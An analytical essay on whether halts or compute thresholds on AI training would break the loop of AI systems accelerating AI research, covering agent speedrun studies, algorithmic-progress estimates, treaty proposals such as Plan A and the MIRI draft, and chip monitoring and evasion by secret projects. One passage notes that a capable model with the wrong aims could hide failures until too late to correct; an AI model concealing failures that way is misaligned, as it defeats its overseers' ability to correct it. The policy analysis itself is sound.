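It is harder to say when the gains would run out. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the move from ordinary to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much pre-training compute, although reasoning models cost more to run. That was a very large gain from post-training, but a laboratory can make it only once. Developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to measure how fast it usually improves. The gains also depend on the base model, because reinforcement learning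 strengthens good answers that the model already sometimes gives. *No Second Run* warns that careless pre-training can reduce the variety of a model's answers, leaving fewer good ones for later reinforcement learning to strengthen. Under a pre-training halt, developers would have to work with their existing base models.

### What agents have achieved in small pre-training runs

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, over 82 records. Eight H100s can perform roughly 10¹⁸ operations in two minutes, a millionth of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, so a compute-threshold halt would not affect research like this.

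METR studied the first 77 records to see where the ideas came from. Early contestants mostly brought in techniques known elsewhere. From January 2025, about a third of the records used inventions. AI agents shared the credit for four records, and METR classed none of their ideas among the deeper ones. But four is a small sample, and recent records by people alone look much the same. One of the agents discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

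METR then ran its own agents on the contest in 2026 and summarised their ability as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human expert produce the same improvement. Agents do better than experts on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones. METR estimated that a 1 per cent speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record.

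The agents started from a record set in March 2026. Each could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR repeated their best runs many times, because training times vary and a lucky run can look like progress. The repeated runs showed no improvement from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real speed-up of about 1.5 per cent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70 per cent of the leading agents' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and doubted that they would help with other models.

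The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people spend $1,000 to get a 1 per cent improvement, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if they spend $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The agents spent most of their money on experiments, probably inefficiently, but METR thinks cheaper experiments would not have changed the largest speed-up much. On this evidence, mid-2026 agents working alone added little to pre-training research, even at a scale where they could run experiments freely. People working with agents may achieve considerably more, but METR did not test that combination.

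The human results in the contest also give evidence about β, the term in the growth equation for how fast ideas get harder to find. As training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, each 1 per cent improvement took about the same amount of work. Taken at face value, this puts β close to zero, which would mean that frozen researchers hardly slow down. METR doubts that the work per improvement would stay this stable over a wider range. The contestants, unlike frozen researchers, could also improve as they worked. One said that good ideas had become scarcer while his tools and intuition had improved, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

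### Do small discoveries work in large models?

At least one discovery from the speedrun has carried over to large models. Muon, a method of adjusting weights during training, first appeared there and later helped train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two of the largest open models of their time. To find out how typical this is, we need to know how much computing past innovations required and whether small tests could have shown their value.

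*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in two strong open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it adds up the compute used for every model in the paper that introduced it. The total for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a single run 25,000 times as large as all the Transformer paper's experiments combined.

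Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if each project had been capped at the amount of compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s. A quarter of the 36 needed almost no training, because they carry out the same calculations more efficiently and researchers only have to check the speed. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

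However, the computing used for innovations that did need training grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median project will use 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. A cap on each project's total would then begin to matter. But most compute-threshold proposals limit single runs, and a project can divide the same total among hundreds of runs.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish, and later work confirming that an idea holds up in large models. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of computing have little reason to use it sparingly, so some could probably have made the same discovery with less.

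Gundlach and colleagues give the best evidence that small runs are not enough. They define the gain from a new method as a function $f(C)$ of the computing used: the new method needs only $C/f(C)$ to match what the old method achieves with $C$. If $f$ is the same at every scale, a small experiment measures the gain correctly. But suppose a model's error above some unavoidable minimum falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ with the old method and as $C^{-\alpha'}$ with the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives

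$$f(C) = k\,C^{\,1-\alpha/\alpha'}$$

for some constant $k$. If $\alpha'$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gain keeps growing as runs get bigger, and a small experiment underestimates it.

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, the main kind of language model before 2017, with up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. By contrast, a Transformer with modern refinements improved with scale at almost the same rate as one with the original components. Together, all the refinements they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten.

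Researchers extrapolating to about 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023 but far below the largest, estimate that algorithmic progress since LSTMs has improved training efficiency by a factor of 3,360. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. In very small runs, they estimate that all the innovations since LSTMs together improve efficiency by less than a factor of 100. They conclude that limits on computing could slow algorithmic progress substantially, because people working under those limits would lose some of the gains and might overlook ideas that look unimpressive in small tests.

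The Transformer, which appears in both studies, suggests that their seemingly conflicting findings are compatible. It is the most scale-dependent innovation known, yet its inventors needed very little computing to find it. Its advantage grew with scale but was already large enough to see in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues detected the difference in slope using models small enough to fit on a phone. An automated laboratory could do the same during a halt by testing each idea on models of several small sizes and keeping the ideas whose advantage grows with size.

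The other change shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used small models to study how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. They recommended too little data, partly because their models were so small, and others corrected the rule only in 2022, after larger experiments. The mistake mattered relatively little at first and more as runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it brought a 3.7-fold gain for runs of about 10²² FLOP.

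Gundlach and colleagues' figures depend on extrapolating from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs thousands of times larger. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho calls a similar extrapolation heroic. He also doubts that new algorithms explain most recent progress, and suspects that better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test in their experiments, matters more. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches the opposite policy conclusion from Gundlach and colleagues, arguing that even strict hardware controls would not stop progress in language models. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the best models of its day although its developers worked with restricted hardware.

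Scale dependence therefore limits what a laboratory can learn from very small runs, but it would constrain research less under a 10²⁴ FLOP limit. A run at that limit is about 75 times larger than the ones for which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain in the thousands. Below that limit, researchers could discover and use most of the scale-dependent improvements known today, and only ideas that need larger runs would have to wait.

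### Smaller loops around one large run

Even a permitted pre-training run can be too expensive to repeat. The team that trained the 801 model could afford only one full-length run, so it could not complete the loop of measuring the finished model, changing the recipe and training again. Smaller experiments helped only with simple questions. When architecture, data and training code interact, an experiment large enough to separate their effects costs nearly as much as the full run.

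Instead, the team closed several smaller loops around the run. Agents watched the model's internal measurements, traced anomalies to a piece of code or a data source, proposed a fix and checked whether the anomaly disappeared. The 801 model sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts. In the second pilot, the work looked evenly shared on average, but agents noticed that two layers were badly unbalanced. People and agents resolved five such problems in about a month.

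Another loop dealt with the training recipe. Because a base model's test scores do not reliably predict how well it will respond to post-training, the team briefly fine-tuned intermediate versions to see how much each could gain, and used the results to plan the next stage. The team completed this loop only a few times during the project, since each pass needed a large part of a training run. It completed the loops for preparing data much more often. Agents wrote programs to find websites, collect pages and sort good text from bad, and the team gave each program its own test so that agents could compare versions quickly.

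After 1 trillion tokens, the main run's average benchmark score was about nine points above the first pilot's. After 3 trillion, the main run scored 59.94 and the second pilot 56.48. The finished base model beat an earlier open model of the same size, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but not the somewhat larger and newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

None of this closed the self-improvement loop. The team postponed full post-training until a later release, so nobody has yet used 801 to help build its successor.

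A halt might also make such runs easier to repeat. The 801 run used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may need as many as 100,000 GPUs, which supply 2.4 million GPU-hours a day. If a company could no longer use them for a large run, it would have enough computing for several 801-sized runs every day. Each run would still take time, because adding chips can't speed up training indefinitely. But the company could train dozens of complete models side by side with different recipes, post-train them all and keep the best. It could then close the loop that the 801 team lacked the computing to close, at a scale well below the frontier.

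### How long would a threshold hold?

Suppose a rule limits every training run to 10²⁴ FLOP, and take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as the size of a large frontier run today. A permitted run then has a 500th of the computing. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the best permitted model catches up with today's frontier model after

$$t = \frac{\ln 500}{\ln r}$$

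years. The answer depends almost entirely on $r$, and estimates of it differ enormously.

The most common figure is 3, which comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues that looked at language models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists other estimates close to it, including Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of about 6, based on combining many benchmarks into one scale to compare models from different periods.

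*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest rates. For each capability level reached between 2023 and 2025, it tracks how quickly the smallest training run needed to reach that level shrank. The median rate across levels is 16× per year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement is 60×. Unlike the figure of 3, these rates include gains from post-training. However, the trend for each level is based on only a few models, and newer models may be more closely tuned to the benchmarks.

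At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6 when model size and data stay the same. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10, but he thinks the true figure could easily be from 2 to 50.

| Yearly gain | Basis of the estimate | Years to catch up at a constant rate | Years to catch up with fixed research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
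| 1.6 | Same model size and data | 13.2 | 32 |
| 3 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 5.7 | 13.6 |
| 6 | Many benchmarks on one scale | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| 16 | Models of 2023–2025, median | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| 60 | Models of 2023–2025, weighted average | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Laboratories achieved these rates while adding researchers and chips every year, and the last column corrects for that. If research effort stopped growing, progress would start at the same rate and then slow as ideas became harder to find. With the growth equation and Davidson and Houlden's assumed β of 0.25, the wait more than doubles in every row. A halt would not necessarily stop research effort from growing, but a company that can't sell stronger models may have less money to spend on research.

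Scale dependence is another reason to expect slower progress during a halt. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the measured rate of efficiency growth depends on which older method is used for comparison. If a developer keeps using one modern design, called a mixture of experts, in ever larger runs, its efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs but stays at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The developer invents nothing, but benefits more from old inventions as the runs get bigger. With runs fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP, this apparent progress stops, and only new methods or better data bring the permitted model closer to the frontier one.

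Much recent catching up may come from distillation, in which small models imitate large ones. Ho mentions an early case in which the copy kept 97 per cent of the original's ability for 3 per cent of the training compute. During a threshold halt, a laboratory could distil its strongest existing model into a permitted one, so the small model might get close to the frontier sooner than the table suggests. But the original would no longer improve, and a copy nearly as good as the AI researcher already at work mainly saves money. To restart the loop, the permitted model has to be better than that researcher, which the laboratory will by then have improved with scaffolds and any post-training the rule allows.

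Using AI to do research could make the wait much shorter. If it doubles the pace of research, every time in the constant-rate column halves, so 5.7 years becomes 2.8. Fully automated research could be far faster. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, automated researchers whose ability stays fixed achieve the nine doublings in a factor of 500 in about seven months. That probably underestimates how long a threshold would hold, because their measure of software also counts gains that don't reduce the compute needed for training. Still, a limit that would hold for years against human researchers might hold for only a year or two against automated ones, even if the automated ones never improved.

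Once a permitted model becomes better at research than the existing researcher, a fixed limit no longer holds AI researchers' ability constant. Each further gain in efficiency lets the laboratory train a better model within the limit and use it for research. A compute-threshold halt is therefore temporary unless regulators keep lowering the limit or slow the research itself, as Barnett recommends in *The Closing Window*.

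### Would a halt push researchers towards efficient algorithms?

Some critics argue that a halt on large runs would backfire. Today the most able researchers spend much of their time making huge runs work. The critics expect that if those runs became illegal, many of these researchers would explore a wider range of ideas, including neglected designs that need far less computing. Competition might also grow, because a small company could afford the largest permitted run and would need better algorithms to win. If one of these groups found a much more efficient way to build AI, the halt would have made dangerous AI arrive sooner.

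In a 2025 study, Barnett thinks strict caps on training runs could plausibly turn researchers towards innovations that need little computing to develop and are most useful for small models. DeepSeek-V3 fits this pattern.

The main objection is that ideas depend on cheap computing more than their inventors admit. According to a reply included in *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, published papers omit the trial and error behind their results, which researchers would never have attempted if each trial had cost more. The reply's other claims are that a shortage of computing has tended to push people into hand-made adjustments with no lasting value, and that most of the clever algorithms would not exist if the price of computing had stayed fixed.

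This objection is strongest against a halt that also restricts experiments. A rule that stops only the largest training runs would let laboratories keep all their chips, and researchers might even have modestly more computing for experiments than before. If 90 per cent of a laboratory's research computing already goes to experiments, as Cunningham and colleagues report for OpenAI in 2024, moving the other 10 per cent to experiments would give them about 11 per cent more. By the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much computing contributes to research, that would raise research effort by about 4 per cent.

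Any large effect would therefore have to come from people changing what they work on. That is possible, but laboratories already have a strong incentive to look for efficient algorithms, since one that halves the computing needed makes their largest run twice as effective. A halt would weaken that incentive, because nobody could use such an algorithm at full scale until the halt ended. It would also make ideas that work within the limit relatively more valuable, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

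The redirection claim is most convincing for designs very different from today's. A laboratory in a race can't easily spend two years on a new approach that starts out worse than a Transformer, because its competitors will release several better models in that time. During a halt, the laboratory would fall behind much less by trying. Automated researchers would make such exploration easier, but the agents tested so far have mostly adjusted settings in existing programs and given up on new ideas after a few poor results.

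## Does unused research mean that the loop is only suspended?

One objection is that a halt suspends the loop without breaking it. A laboratory that isn't allowed to use its ideas during a halt can still store them, and its first training run after the halt could use them all. The new model would be a better researcher than the frozen ones, so the loop would restart with better software than it had when it stopped.

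How much this weakens the case for a halt depends mainly on whether the stored ideas work when somebody tries them, and on how the halt ends.

### Which ideas keep

An idea takes almost no resources to store, but testing it may take a lot. How much of that testing a laboratory can do during a halt depends on the kind of idea.

| Kind of idea | What running existing models can show | What small training runs add | What only a large run shows |
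|---|---|---|---|
| Chip code (faster programs for the same calculation) | Whether the results are right and how much time it saves | Little | Whether it stays reliable on thousands of chips for weeks |
| Data and ways of preparing it | Whether the answers in it are correct | Whether a small model learns more from it | Whether a large model needs more variety |
| Algorithms (model designs, ways of adjusting weights) | Whether the reasoning behind them is sound | How big the advantage is, and whether it grows with size | Whether that trend continues |
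| Training recipes (settings, mixture and order of data) | Very little | Rough rules for adapting the settings to larger models | Whether all the parts work together |

Chip code is the safest thing to store because, as Barnett found, checking it takes almost no training. It is written for a particular chip and loses value when a new generation of chips arrives, but frozen agents can rewrite it.

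Data is less certain. Existing models can generate huge amounts of it and check the answers, but a lack of variety may only show up during training, as it did in the 801 pilots. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning that were prepared for a frozen model may also be too easy for its successor, because a model learns most from tasks it solves only some of the time.

New algorithms and training recipes would remain mostly untested under an inference-only halt, whereas under a compute-threshold halt laboratories could test them at several small sizes and discard the failures. The surviving ideas would be more reliable, so the objection that the loop is only suspended is stronger against a halt on large runs than against a halt on all training.

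### Using everything at once

Even good ideas can fail in combination, as a penalty in the 801 training code did with the optimiser. A laboratory with 40 untested changes has 780 pairs that might clash in the same way. Even if none of the changes interacted and each had a 95 per cent chance of working in a large run, the chance that all 40 worked would be only 13 per cent.

The gains can also overlap. Ten methods that each cut the computing needed by a fifth would together cut it by 89 per cent if they were independent, but by only a fifth if they all removed the same waste.

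A sensible laboratory would start with small combinations of the stored ideas and keep a working older recipe to fall back on. If one change out of 40 spoiled a run, the laboratory could find it in about six further runs by removing half of the remaining possible causes each time, provided the fault appeared early and had a single cause. After a strict halt, it could also use all its chips for the small experiments it had missed, running many in parallel. The restart would therefore probably come in several steps over weeks or months, and the first large run would use only some of the stored ideas.

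### How much delay survives the restart

Suppose that none of these problems arises, every idea works and the laboratory can use them all on the day the halt ends. The growth equation shows how much delay would remain. Let a perfect halt last for a time $T$, during which frozen researchers raise software, on paper, to a level $S_T$. With full feedback, the loop would have reached that level sooner, after a time $t_1(S_T)$. When the halt ends, the loop continues from there, so every later level of software arrives late by

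$$D = T - t_1(S_T)$$

In the example with invented values, frozen researchers needed 20 months for five doublings, while the uninterrupted loop needed 2.7 months. A 20-month halt would therefore delay all later progress by about 17 months, even though the laboratory would lose none of its discoveries. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, a nine-month halt causes a lasting delay of about six months, and a five-year halt causes one of about four and a half years. Testing and training would add to these delays.

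By the same formula, storage almost cancels a halt if AI adds little to research. Discoveries then arrive about as fast during the halt as they would have without it, so $t_1(S_T)$ is close to $T$ and the delay is close to zero. Suppose governments stopped only the largest training runs while people still did most of the research. Better models would not appear until the halt ended, but soon afterwards AI would be about as capable as it would have been without the halt. So the objection is strongest when there is hardly any loop to break. Even then, a strict halt would delay AI more, because it would also stop most experiments and so slow the discoveries.

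Defenders of a halt can add that AI researchers frozen at their current ability enlarge the stock of unused research at a falling rate. This argument is sound if the halt also limits chips. Otherwise it is doubtful, because a company could keep the rate steady by buying more chips and running more copies.

The first new models after a halt could be well beyond anything that anyone had tested, a drawback that $D$ doesn't include. Without a halt, people would have had at least some experience with each intermediate model before the next one arrived.

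### More chips make the restart faster

With the same chips as before, the restarted loop would run no faster than an uninterrupted loop at the same level of software. More chips would speed it up by allowing more experiments and more copies of the AI researchers.

Tom Davidson raised this problem in July 2026 in a critique of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for slowing AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan aims to delay superintelligence to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the same scenario if development continued at full speed. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to hold back software progress while the world's stock of chips keeps growing.

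In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. He uses the AI Futures Project's own estimates that computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and about 100-fold again by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

| If the deal breaks down in | Computing compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
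|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | about 100 times | 25 times | about two weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000 times | about 600 times | less than a day |

All these figures concern chips. Davidson gives no number for the stored research, which he treats as a separate danger. Under Plan A, companies may look for new algorithms but must publish them, and the countries in the agreement then decide which are too dangerous to use. He argues that anyone who broke the deal could gain a large advantage almost instantly by using all the banned techniques.

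"Almost instantly" is right for a better scaffold or a more efficient way to run an existing model. A technique that changes how models learn takes at least one training run to produce a better model, and several such techniques may need more than one. More chips and better algorithms would shorten those runs, but they would still take time.

In replies to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, readers made a similar objection to the chip figures. One pointed out that if a result takes a week to arrive, more computing power won't make it arrive sooner. Another argued that AI models learn difficult new skills mainly through retraining, so thinking a hundred times as fast as people doesn't make the whole research process a hundred times as fast. If chips could not shorten 5 per cent of a year-long intelligence explosion, the explosion would still take at least 18 days with unlimited computing.

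The figures also depend heavily on the assumed fivefold effect. An earlier AI Futures Project model estimated that ten times the computing for experiments raises research effort only about 2.5 times. Applied in the same way, that estimate would make the explosion about 6 times as fast in 2033 and 39 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would otherwise take a year would then take two months or nine days, which is still alarming. The estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the extra AI researchers that the chips could run.

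Davidson also worries that, as chips spread and algorithms become public, more companies and countries could start an intelligence explosion of their own. Each has a reason to move first if it suspects that another will. How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster changes little. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent, the chips gathered under the deal could create a new danger.

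### What the AI Futures authors reply

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by AI Futures, counts Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones. AI Futures had also anticipated it. According to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the group deals with the problem in a supplement and through "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement in which each country can disable or destroy the other's data centres if the other breaks the deal.

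Kokotajlo accepts the premise about chips. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says that if an agreement broke down, the race could restart with about ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so everything would go faster. He therefore wants any data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it collapses, which would return the world to roughly where it was before.

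That would take away the extra chips but leave the research. Nobody can withdraw a published algorithm, so the race would restart with the old number of chips and years of new ideas. The reply therefore addresses the quantified part of Davidson's critique but barely addresses the other part. The duty to publish may still help by reducing the stock of unused research, because a company gains less from developing an algorithm that its competitors can also use.

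Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall, but he leans towards the opposite policy, at least to begin with. Governments would stop computing power from growing and let software improve slowly. Laboratories would use discoveries under supervision as they made them, so far fewer would pile up unused. He admits two serious drawbacks. Better algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and improving AI through larger models is probably safer than improving it through cleverer designs whose reasoning people can't read. He isn't sure which policy is safer, but he thinks it would be easier to add chips later than to persuade countries to destroy them.

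### An earlier model of the same worry

The argument that a pause can backfire is older than Plan A. In 2023, Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* looked at the takeoff, the period in which AI can do most intellectual work and capability rises explosively. Riché treats capability as the sum of three terms:

$$\log(\text{investment}) + \log(\text{hardware efficiency}) + \log(\text{software efficiency})$$

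The takeoff starts when the sum of the gains from software, money and chips reaches a fixed level. If a pause has kept software one order of magnitude lower, money and chips must contribute one order of magnitude more before the takeoff starts. That leaves more software improvements still to be made, the kind AI researchers can make fastest. The larger computers used for training can also run more copies of the finished model.

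Riché illustrated this with faster investment and argued that a pause in software progress would have a similar effect. In the model, tripling how fast developers scaled up their spending before the takeoff raised the takeoff's top speed from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the effect of extra copies, the top speed rose only from 25.5 to 28. Riché calls the numbers illustrative, chose some parameters arbitrarily and spent 33 hours on the work.

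The result depends on the strong assumptions that each of the three terms has a fixed pool of possible improvement and that developers use up these pools far faster once the takeoff begins. A commenter objected that the pool for investment doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on chips. Riché also assumed that a takeoff starts as soon as AI is capable enough, but an enforced halt on training could delay it past that point.

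The pause in Riché's model also stops research, so the improvements are still undiscovered when the takeoff begins. If research continues during a training halt, laboratories will have found some of them by the restart. The restart would then be more abrupt, but fewer improvements would be left for the explosion that follows. The model therefore supports the general worry about uneven progress more than any specific claim about a training halt.

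One of Riché's suggestions favours work on scaffolds during a halt. It may be safer to get ten very expensive automated researchers in 2029, by building elaborate software around a weaker model, than to get 10,000 cheap ones in 2030, because people would first encounter the new ability while it was still scarce.

### Safety research accumulates too

Research on making AI safe also stays usable during a halt, and the first new model can benefit from it. Kokotajlo considers this a main reason to delay. He thinks a few months would probably not be enough to learn how to build a superintelligence that shares human values, because developers may have to stop, reassess and repeat training runs several times. A capable model with the wrong aims could also hide some failures until it was too late to correct them. He doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but finds it plausible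 that a billion trustworthy human-level AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve the problem in a few years.

A halt today would not provide such researchers, but the frozen models could help study the internals of existing systems, look for signs of deception and build better tests. Under an inference-only halt, they could not train a model in a new way to see whether it came out safer. Safety methods that work through training would therefore remain untested, like the rest of the unused research, and might fail when combined with the new algorithms.

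A larger stock of unused capability research would also make safety research done during the halt less applicable to the models trained afterward. Even if safety researchers studied the frozen models thoroughly, they would need their results to hold for much stronger models, possibly with different designs.

So a halt helps safety most if safety research grows faster than the stock of ideas for making AI more capable. Governments and companies can influence that by deciding what researchers work on during the halt. Some of what safety needs depends more on calendar time than on research. Legislators, courts and the public think at human speed, and a two-year halt gives them two more years to deliberate, however much unused research the laboratories accumulate.

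### When a suspended loop differs from a broken one

During an indefinite halt, a suspended loop looks the same as a broken one, and unused research matters only because it tempts people to break the halt. That temptation grows because each new idea raises the reward for breaking the rule, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a secret project would need. Zvi reports that Plan A rejects a complete shutdown partly because of an expectation that such an agreement would become unstable over time. Plan A would still let the pause continue for as long as the safety problems remained unsolved.

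If the halt has a planned end, everyone knows that the loop is only suspended. Companies would have a good reason to save up ideas, data and chips for the restart, but governments would also have time to decide how it should go. They could raise the permitted size of training runs in steps, allow a few new techniques at a time, and require tests of each new model before anyone used it for research. Laboratories would then work with the intermediate models that an abrupt restart would skip. The saved ideas would still speed up progress, but the rules would control how fast it went.

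Stored research does the most harm if the halt collapses suddenly. Developers would have little time to test combinations and a strong incentive to skip the tests, since a competitor might be trying the same ideas. The main protection would be the length of the first training run, which would give other countries some time to notice. Davidson fears that time could be too short if chips had multiplied in the meantime. He also doubts that a country would carry out the threat to destroy a rival's data centres, because it would lose its own in return and the rival might already have copied its weights and algorithms elsewhere.

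Other countries might not agree that a violation had happened. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that radar stations can detect a nuclear launch, but a panel of quarrelling experts would have to interpret the evidence that a country had broken an AI agreement. While they argued, that country could finish its first training run and use the new model to work on the next one.

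## What would a halt have to cover to cut the loop?

During a halt, the loop could continue through new pre-training, post-training, small experiments, scaffold work or extra copies of the AI systems doing the research. It could also restart later from stored research. The main proposals for a halt are meant to prevent or delay superintelligence, but they would close different routes.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training, monitor AI chips and ban some research. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the two countries stop all new training for a time and then resume it under joint rules.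 The group also describes Plan S, a long shutdown, which it says might be the better choice. A fourth proposal, from September 2026, would ban only the research that makes AI better at improving AI.

| Route | MIRI draft | Plan A | Plan S | Ban on self-improvement research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pre-training | Illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP | Stops, then resumes under a shared ceiling on capability | Stops | Legal for specialised models |
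| Post-training | Illegal above 10²³ FLOP | Stops, then resumes under the same ceiling | Stops | Legal, except to teach AI research |
| Small experiments | No approval needed below 10²² FLOP, but illegal if they serve banned research | Stop, then resume with published results | Illegal if they improve algorithms | Illegal if they make general AI more capable |
| Scaffold work | Unclear | Legal at first, later open to joint bans | Unclear | Illegal for agents that do AI research |
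| Extra copies | Legal, but the coalition can limit chip production | Legal, and the number of chips grows fast | Legal unless governments also remove chips | Legal for other work |
| Stored research | Little, if the research ban works | Public, and countries decide together what to use | Little, if the research ban works | Little, if the research ban works |

### How far limits on training reach

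The MIRI draft limits post-training more tightly because by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these models' weights are public, so a treaty couldn't take them out of use, but it could stop anyone from changing them much. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training, so a developer couldn't escape the rule by continuing to train its strongest existing model in one long run. The limit applies to each run, so a developer could still do several shorter runs in a row. But any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list.

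Anyone may train a model without permission if the training uses less than 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach that threshold. The threshold is about 280 times the compute an agent had for a ten-hour trial in Rank and colleagues' study of automated post-training, and about 10,000 times the compute used in a record run of the NanoGPT speedrun. The limits on training would therefore hardly affect the small experiments in which agents have done most of their AI research so far.

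A fixed compute threshold would weaken over time as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would need only 10²² in a little over four years and could be trained without approval.

Plan A begins with a stricter rule that is close to an inference-only halt. All new training stops worldwide while governments negotiate, and devices would probably check that AI chips are running only existing models. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urges hardware engineers to develop kits that would restrict existing chips to inference.

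Such kits could use the fact that training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. If inspectors replaced the fast cables in a data centre with slow ones, its owner could still serve customers but could not carry out a large training run. Slow cables would not stop small experiments, however, because a small model can train on one or a few chips in a single machine. Inspectors would need other methods for those, and Scher and colleagues suggest measuring power use and repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match.

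No one has yet built monitoring devices secure enough for two governments that distrust each other. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that developing them would take two to five years. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the plan, predicts they will exist within one or two years. Until they do, the MIRI draft would require either on-site inspectors or that the chips be switched off.

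Inspectors also have to find the chips. The MIRI draft covers any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The AI Futures Project estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

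A halt must also cover enough countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching today's frontier, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

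### Can governments ban the research?

The MIRI draft also restricts research, because limits on training weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size could make the treaty's limits too high before anyone could lower them. Researchers might also find an approach other than deep learning that needs far fewer chips.

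The draft restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Countries would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

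Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this because few people can do the research. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The list of approved techniques would also help, because an unfamiliar technique in an inspected training run would suggest secret research.

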